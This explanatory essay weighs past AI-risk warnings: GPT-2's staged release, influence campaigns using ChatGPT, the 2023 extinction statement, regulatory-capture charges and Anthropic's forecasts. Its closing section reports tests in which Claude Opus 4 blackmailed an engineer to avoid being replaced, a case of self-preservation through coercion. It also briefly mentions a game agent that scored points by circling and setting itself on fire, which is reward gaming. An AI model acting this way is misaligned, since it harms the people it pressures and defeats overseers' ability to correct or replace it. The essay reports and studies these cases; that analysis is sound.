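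OpenAI's main answer was that it was testing a practice the field would need later. Jack Clark, its policy director, said during the row that part of the idea was to start a conversation about better approaches. By November other groups had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 offered little protection, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers of "future powerful models" a complete example of a staged release.

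### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse during those nine months. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it seemed to know little about the technology, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the release had prompted their interest. Nobody appeared to be writing code for spam or phishing.

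This was weak evidence of safety because the full model was not yet available to misuse. OpenAI also admitted that it could not observe skilled criminals or governments, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The full model's safety could be properly tested only from November, when anyone could download it.

The model could produce usable propaganda with a person's help. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people fake news articles hand-picked from GPT-2's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on writings from four extremist ideologies, and it learned to imitate them.

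But people had to select the output. In one of the Cornell experiments, the researchers generated 20 continuations of an article with each version of the model and kept the three or four most readable. A propagandist who has to read and discard most of what the model produces saves little work. Solaiman and colleagues also found it difficult to get convincing messages consistently without close human supervision.

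In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher then at Google, went to a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2. He planned to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was right about GPT-2, which "caused exactly zero damage to anyone", but for the wrong reasons. He hadn't been worried about AI at all, and GPT-2 was harmless only because it was incompetent. The people at the dinner who worried about future models were correct, and his reasoning would have misled him about those models.

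No one could establish "exactly zero," since a small spam campaign might leave no trace. Carlini also wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, a company that often warns about future models, so his change of mind suited his new employer. But readers can judge for themselves by looking at what people have done with later models.

### Three claims in one announcement

OpenAI's announcement combined three claims: that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish in full, that models of its kind would become dangerous, and that withholding such models was a useful practice.

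The first claim, which OpenAI made only tentatively, was wrong. No serious harm from GPT-2 has become known in the seven years since its full release.

OpenAI was more confident in its warnings about later models than in those about GPT-2. In February 2019 it expected that its concerns might grow over time, and in August it said that the problems of large models would grow. Solaiman and colleagues also expected someone to eventually build an easy public service for producing text in bulk, which they called a substantial threat. OpenAI built such a service itself, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that were abusing its models in various ways, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

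People have since attempted all four misuses that OpenAI named. Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing, and influence campaigns have used it for the other three. Most of these campaigns reached very few people. OpenAI grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. OpenAI gave a 1 to a China-linked campaign that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, and a 2 to another campaign from China, whose posts often drew replies only from its own accounts. In August 2026 a Russian campaign promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel reached the lower end of category 3, as Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported.

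Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026 did much better. OpenAI graded the Iranian one 4 and the Russian one 5, and they were the first it had considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. They also impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report on one of these events, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

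AI-written text seems to have contributed only modestly to this success. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI says the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to write forged documents and scripts for recordings. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), local employees who did not know whom they were working for produced much of the centre's published research.

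The Iranians depended more on AI. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which were closer to the flood of fake posts OpenAI had feared in 2019. Those comments got few likes, views or replies.

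OpenAI assigns these grades to harm done with its own product. It has an interest in low grades, which suggest that the product does little damage, and in high ones, which make its investigators look effective. Outsiders have confirmed some of the facts. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists on one website, and a Peruvian outlet reported on one of the school events. But nobody outside OpenAI can count the campaigns it failed to notice, and propagandists also use other companies' models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported stopping Iranian attempts to spread state propaganda with Claude (Bezhan, *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*).

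The second claim was therefore right about what people would do with better models. It is less clear how much harm this has caused. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion. OpenAI also deserves limited credit for the forecast, because a prediction that concerns "may grow over time", with no date or level of harm, could hardly have failed.

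The third claim is the hardest to judge. Some researchers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. The trial could show whether researchers would go along with a delay, but not whether a delay prevents harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

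Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the delay slowed down researchers without making anyone safer in the long term. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, but he thought the best protection against technologies that deceive people was to make their power widely known, so that people learn to be sceptical, as they had with Photoshop. That approach did not protect the editors who published the invented journalists seven years later, either.

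Since 2019 OpenAI has kept its most capable models on its own computers and sold access to them. It has obvious commercial reasons for this, but it also lets OpenAI see how people use the models and ban users, which is how it caught the Russians and Iranians. Nobody can monitor or ban a propagandist who runs a model on their own machine. So there is better evidence for permanent control than for the nine-month delay OpenAI tried with GPT-2, although a banned user can still switch to a model that anyone can download.

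### "They said that about GPT-2"

When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, critics pointed out that people had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. This is a fair point about track record. OpenAI was mistaken when it suggested that GPT-2 was too risky to release, so its next warning of that kind deserves less trust. Some of this distrust can reasonably extend to Anthropic, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the 2019 announcement before they co-founded the company. But OpenAI had said that it was unsure, so it should lose less credibility than if it had been confident. And an observer who stops trusting such warnings should still judge the risk as she would have without them.

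GPT-2's harmlessness is very weak evidence about whether later models would be dangerous. Suppose an observer in 2019 thought there was a 50% chance that language models would become dangerous within ten years. An early, clumsy model would probably be harmless either way, say with a probability of 95% if later models were going to be dangerous and 99% if they were not. Learning that GPT-2 was harmless should then lower her estimate from 50% to about 49%. Several generations of much more capable models that nobody managed to misuse would be far stronger evidence that language models were not becoming dangerous.

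The people who worried in 2019 were right that some later model would be dangerous. A company can't defend a warning about its newest model by pointing this out, because it doesn't show whether that model is dangerous.

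## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI had worried about spam and fake news in 2019, but four years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement warning of human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

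Many of the other signatories had no AI company to promote. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; the people who wrote the field's standard textbook; AI professors from Chinese universities; and scientists who study pandemics and nuclear technology. According to the release, nobody from the leadership of Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own AI models, had signed.

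Two weeks earlier, on May 16, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows him suggesting licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. When a senator asked what he would do first, he proposed a federal agency that would license the development of models beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted the agency to concentrate on the few companies, including his own, that were able to train the largest models.

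Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She also wanted every AI company to appoint an ethics official and an ethics board, and said IBM already had both.

Extinction is a less specific threat than Arden's network break-in was. The statement gives no date, probability or mechanism, and no number of safe years would show that it was wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two routes to extinction that people who worry about it usually describe. People could use AI to make weapons, such as a new pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction because it could not achieve those goals if it were switched off.

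Outsiders can test parts of these routes. In 2022, for example, researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. But nobody can combine such tests into a probability of extinction. Most people who heard the 2023 warning therefore had to judge it mainly by who was giving it, and critics soon offered three reasons to distrust those people.

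### Danger as an advertisement

The day after the statement appeared, Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called it something like a "reverse marketing campaign". Most technology companies promise that their products will change people's lives, but these companies were saying that their products could end lives. He wrote that being warned by them was a little like hearing a burglar complain about the locks on your house. He also objected to the comparison with pandemics, because companies choose to build AI, whereas a virus mutates by itself.

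Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had described a related habit in 2021, coining the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. If a firm tells advertisers that its software can control what people buy, and a critic replies that such power is terrifying, both are claiming that the software works without having checked. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, but others have since used the word against people who fear extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists it among the dismissals that such people resent, along with "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

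Criti-hype is a good reason to count evidence carefully, because ten critics who repeat one company's claim about its model add no evidence for it. But the term describes how a belief spreads, and a boast that everyone copied from a press release may still be accurate.

If talk of extinction sells AI, it should have attracted investment. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, six months before the statement, is a simpler explanation. Altman also passed up a chance to advertise his models in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he described them as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work much like a phone's auto-complete. This hardly settles the matter, because a company that is modest in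 front of senators can still boast to investors.

It is more useful to set aside every signatory with something to sell and see who is left. Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio was a university professor. A sales motive cannot explain why they signed, so their signatures still carry some weight after we discount the executives' to almost nothing.

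The signatures are weak evidence of the risk, though. Signing required little, and the signatories had read many of the same arguments, so the 350 names represent far fewer than 350 independent opinions. Equally eminent researchers disagreed, including Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and worked for Meta at the time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about the risk.

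Griffin did not think the statement's marketing value made it false. He wrote in the same article that the danger was "very real indeed".

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender in Scientific American, was one of the angriest replies to the statement. Hanna and Bender argue that the real threat of AI is the harm it already does, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by algorithm, and fake pornography of real people. They say corporate laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct regulators towards imaginary disasters, and that the executives who met President Biden in 2023 gave only "toothless voluntary commitments".

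Hanna and Bender also claim that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, which later models have made hard to defend. Their list of present harms does not depend on that claim.

The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their statement that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain that one worry might displace another because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may also do harm now. For example, a ban on publishing models openly might help stop an uncontrollable AI from emerging, but it could make existing AI systems harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

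Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which would not welcome the nuclear-style controls that the article warns against. But readers can weigh the article's argument about the danger itself, and the reply to it, without knowing who employs anyone. According to the article, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive, and the slow transition to a fully automated economy would give people many chances to stop. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system much cleverer than its makers could manipulate them into helping it.

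Swoboda and colleagues also break the distraction argument into premises. The premises are that talk of extinction has four effects and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect of talk about extinction | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
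| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and investment could also pay for work on present harms |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Executives of rich industries usually dominate, and fear of extinction strengthens the case for binding rules |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of this, and Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" |
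| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The last reply is the most persuasive, because the bills and the veto are public record. The others rest largely on single examples. The paper also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose, but that interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are likely. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer, as Agüera y Arcas does.

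Experiments can show what would have happened without the warnings, at least for ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

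In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more worried that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points on a 5-point scale. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. This was the only result that favours the critics, and it fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, the difference disappeared. In that experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

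A few alarming headlines do not seem to make the public stop worrying about biased software. But Hanna and Bender were chiefly worried about regulators. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a senator with time for one AI bill has to choose. Nobody has tested whether such headlines change senators' priorities. A strong effect would be a reason to divide officials' time differently, but it would not change the probability of extinction.

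### Bootleggers and Baptists

The third charge concerns Altman's proposed license. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year in tests and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 100% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company might gladly pay that to get rid of the start-up. The economist George Stigler described this use of regulation in 1971, and it is still what most people in AI policy mean by regulatory capture.

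In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules find public support. Some places in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists supplied a moral case that politicians could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could not have done. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the model to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists.

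Regulatory capture can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than the officials who would regulate them. Lawmakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, and these people work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, adds that the process need not be corrupt.

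The model is good at predicting who will support a rule, but it can't show whether the Baptists are right about drink. It also applies to a rule's opponents. People who sincerely believe in open scientific publication may oppose an AI law alongside investors who only want to avoid its costs.

Those who accuse others of capture have interests too. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some corporate accusers, citing LeCun and Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. It defines capture more broadly than Stigler did, as any policy against the public interest that results from the industry's influence, so a law that is too weak can also be a product of capture.

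The difference matters because most of the experts they interviewed feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. They conducted the 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of these, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Start-ups that can't afford the computers are shut out even without a licensing requirement.

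### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI mostly did not welcome strict regulation when it came, which counts against the charge that AI companies were frightening governments into it. While Altman was touring the world calling for oversight, *Time* magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In 2022 the company had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to weaken the same law by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for the strictest rules.

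A California bill, SB 1047, offered another test in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, saying that it could burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller models.

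In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. OpenAI had already asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. Anthropic opposed the freeze, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic supported it.

OpenAI's record does not fit well with a plan to win strict rules that would crush its rivals. It fits better with the suspicion that the company risked little by asking for licensing, which Congress was unlikely to enact, and then resisted laws that might take effect. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The explanation could also be innocent, since a person can want a national licensing agency and still think a particular state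 bill is badly written. But when a company endorses regulation in general and opposes most actual proposals, observers should doubt its sincerity more.

Fear also seems to be a minor part of the industry's case against regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles and noted the reasons people gave for policies that favoured the industry. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the nation must not fall behind. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause a catastrophe.

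The study has limits. The researchers chose a quarter of the articles because they dealt with capture, and the two people who classified the articles initially fully agreed on the methods of influence in only 21 of them. Even so, the result suggests that anyone looking for captured AI policy should pay at least as much attention to reassuring claims as to alarming ones. Birhane and colleagues also mention a political fund, backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with tens of millions of dollars pledged to promote "industry-friendly policies".

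### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic supported more of these laws than OpenAI did, so the charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

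Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark (2025), the former OpenAI policy director who co-founded Anthropic. Clark recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find "true creatures", while others spend huge sums to persuade them that they are seeing only clothes.

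Much of this is metaphor, and nobody can test whether a model is a creature, but people can check some of the essay's other claims. Clark writes that Anthropic's newest model shows more signs of recognising its own situation, and that AI tools are writing significant pieces of code for their successors. He also recalls a 2016 program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that scored more points.

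A suspicious reader could find support for Sacks in Clark's statement in the essay that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But Clark asks the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, children's safety and how their models misbehave.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, which is a good answer to the claim that the law hurts start-ups. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, but this is a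 weaker answer because the start-ups that buy Claude are not the ones that would compete with it.

Even with the exemption, large companies could gain from the law in a subtler way. Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors bear the same costs. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy, so SB 53 added little to its costs while binding its large rivals. The law also bound Anthropic if it later wanted to stop publishing one.

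Amodei's statement was mostly about politics. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, praised the president's AI plan, and denied that Claude was unusually biased. He did not defend Clark's fears, and Sacks had not said what was wrong with them. The two sides argued for a week about whether Anthropic was trying to profit from a danger, but they did not discuss whether the danger existed.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). By then he had a stronger case. In July, according to Quartz (2026), Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, including those that anyone can download, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Companies that give their models away compete with Anthropic, which sells access to its own, and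 a testing requirement could delay or block their releases. But nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so someone with no stake in Anthropic's business might propose the same rule.

### If the motive were proved

Suppose a journalist obtained a memo in which Altman told his staff that licensing would eliminate the competition. People should then stop counting his testimony as evidence of danger, but they should keep whatever estimate of the risk they had formed from other evidence. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Someone who started from that figure and moved to 6% after hearing Altman should go back to 5%.

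In a historical parallel, the chemical company DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, fought restrictions on these ozone-damaging gases for years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and critics noticed that it stood to profit from selling substitutes. The ozone layer was thinning regardless of DuPont's motives. Even *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which accuses some AI critics of inflating threats to terrify the public, acknowledges that algorithmic systems can pose real threats.

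But the memo ought to change what people think of the license. A senator who read it should ask who chose the capability threshold, whether a new company could afford the tests, and who would decide to revoke a license. She might also ask someone else to write the bill. Wei and colleagues suggest hiring more technical experts in government, funding research that does not depend on the industry, and having independent reviewers examine proposed rules. If extinction is a serious risk, a law written for OpenAI's benefit could be worse than useless, because it might leave OpenAI free to take the risks that worried people.

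## Anthropic's forecasts about code, jobs and biology, and how to score them

The extinction statement of 2023 gave no date, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Dario Amodei, who signed it as Anthropic's chief executive, has made other forecasts with deadlines, some of which have passed. His critics and defenders both cite these forecasts, often without the qualifications he attached to them.

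Dario Amodei made the first of the three forecasts in July 2023, in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) to a Senate subcommittee. He made the second in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He made the third in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

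| Made in | Forecast | Time limit | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | In causing harm with biology, "AI systems will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" | 2 to 3 years (July 2025 to July 2026) | "A substantial risk", if nobody puts safeguards in place |
| March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and later "essentially all" of it | 3 to 6 months for 90% (September 2025 at the latest), 12 months for the rest (March 2026) | "I think" for the 90%, "may" for the rest |
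| May 2025 | AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs and raises unemployment to 10–20% | 1 to 5 years (May 2026 to May 2030) | "Could" |

The wording in the last row is Axios's summary of what Amodei said, not a direct quotation.

### Code

Amodei was talking about programming in general and did not say whose code he meant. After the six months were over, a column in The Information, a technology news site, described the forecast as being about "90% of all code".

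Anthropic's published figures show that Claude wrote a single-digit percentage of the company's code in February 2025, when it launched its programming tool Claude Code, and more than 80% in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reported that the share passed 90% in September 2026. So even inside Anthropic, Claude reached 90% about a year after the last date Amodei had given. The company reported a little over 80% two months after the deadline for "essentially all".

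No comparable count exists for all code, because most companies keep their software private and don't record which lines an AI wrote. But Anthropic's engineers use its tools more heavily than almost anyone. If they had not reached 90% by September 2025, the rest of the world had not either. On the broad reading, the forecast had not come true by its deadline, and nobody knows when it will.

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that the September figure comes from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The company had an obvious interest in impressive numbers. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares from Anthropic and some existing shareholders at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. But investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so a figure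 there is more credible than a remark made on stage. Anthropic still decides what counts as code written by Claude, and no outsider has measured the share.

The percentage is also weaker evidence about programmers' jobs than it seems. In March 2025 Amodei said that a human would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these tasks. He expected AI to take over the tasks eventually, but gave no date.

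### Jobs

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a month after the earliest date in the jobs forecast. By November it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if unemployment rose to 10%, the low end of the forecast, about 10 million more people would be out of work.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are far below that. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Both totals depend on the reasons employers give, and a company may find it less embarrassing to credit AI than to admit that sales are poor. The totals also leave out people who were never hired, the group Amodei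 was most worried about.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, looked at the evidence in July 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude is often used to automate than among other workers. But he also found that employers had been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. So there is some evidence for the direction of Amodei's forecast, at least for people starting their careers, but none for its size.

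McCrory's reassurance deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's alarm, since a company that sells software to employers benefits if the public believes the software doesn't put people out of work. His strongest evidence is government employment data, which any economist can reanalyse, whereas only Anthropic has the full records of how people use Claude.

The deadline for the jobs forecast is still more than three years away. Suppose that in May 2025 a listener gave it a 40% chance of coming true, and thought the jump in unemployment, if it came, was equally likely at any point between May 2026 and May 2030. By November 2026, an eighth of that period had passed without the jump. If that was all she had learned, she should have lowered her estimate only to about 37%. If unemployment is still low in May 2029, her estimate should fall to about 14%. It is too early to call the forecast a failure,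 or to treat a slow market for graduates as proof that it was right.

Amodei has made the scoring harder by changing what he says. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He can cite the May 2026 remark if unemployment stays low and the June one if it soars. A fair scorer judges each statement separately and doesn't let a later one replace his May 2025 forecast.

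He had mixed incentives in making that forecast. Axios noted that he gave the interview after a day on stage praising how well his products could do human work. He also suggested a tax that might take 3% of AI companies' revenue, which he said was obviously not in his economic interest. The tax would indeed be against his interest, but he risked little by suggesting it because Congress is unlikely to pass it.

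### Biology

Anthropic based its forecast about biology on six months of research with biosecurity experts into whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed for certain steps in using biology to cause harm. Amodei testified that AI in 2023 could do so for some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He gave senators only a coarse summary and offered more in private, so the public had little to check.

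He forecast what AI would enable people to do without safeguards, not that anyone would do it. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version that leaves out the condition about safeguards, in which AI would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". No such attack is known, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because Anthropic and other companies did add safeguards. Someone who heard only the spoken version might miss this.

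Evaluators can still test the ability itself by using a version of a model from which the company has removed the safeguards, as Anthropic does in some of its evaluations. Anthropic grades its models on a four-level scale. In March 2025, Amodei said that a Level 3 model could let an unskilled person do things with dangerous weapons that would otherwise take, for example, a doctorate in virology, and that the company's models might reach that level within the year.

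Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 at Level 3, largely because of concerns about nuclear and biological weapons. This was 22 months after the testimony, slightly earlier than forecast. But Anthropic described the step as a precaution, saying that it could no longer rule out that the model had the ability, which is a weaker claim than saying that it did. Anthropic was also judging the result of its own forecast.

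Outside evidence is less alarming, at least for the models of that time. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks. AI models often do very well on written biology questions, but someone who can get a correct answer may still fail at the laboratory work.

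More recent models are considerably better, so the trial can't establish what was true in July 2026, when the three years ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons and concludes that the model is no more capable than the best one Anthropic already had. This compares two of the company's own products, and an outsider can't judge from it how dangerous either one is. Amodei seems to have been right that the risk would grow quickly, but nobody has publicly shown that AI can fill in "all" the missing pieces.

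### The staged blackmail

One of the best-known stories about a dangerous AI comes from safety tests, though people often treat it as a forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in tests. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

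The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied the new system had different values. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other ways to object, such as emailing pleas to managers, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic concluded that the troubling behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

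The following month Anthropic published a larger study, which found that models from other companies would also blackmail people. Opus 4's blackmail rate in this study was as high as 96%, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

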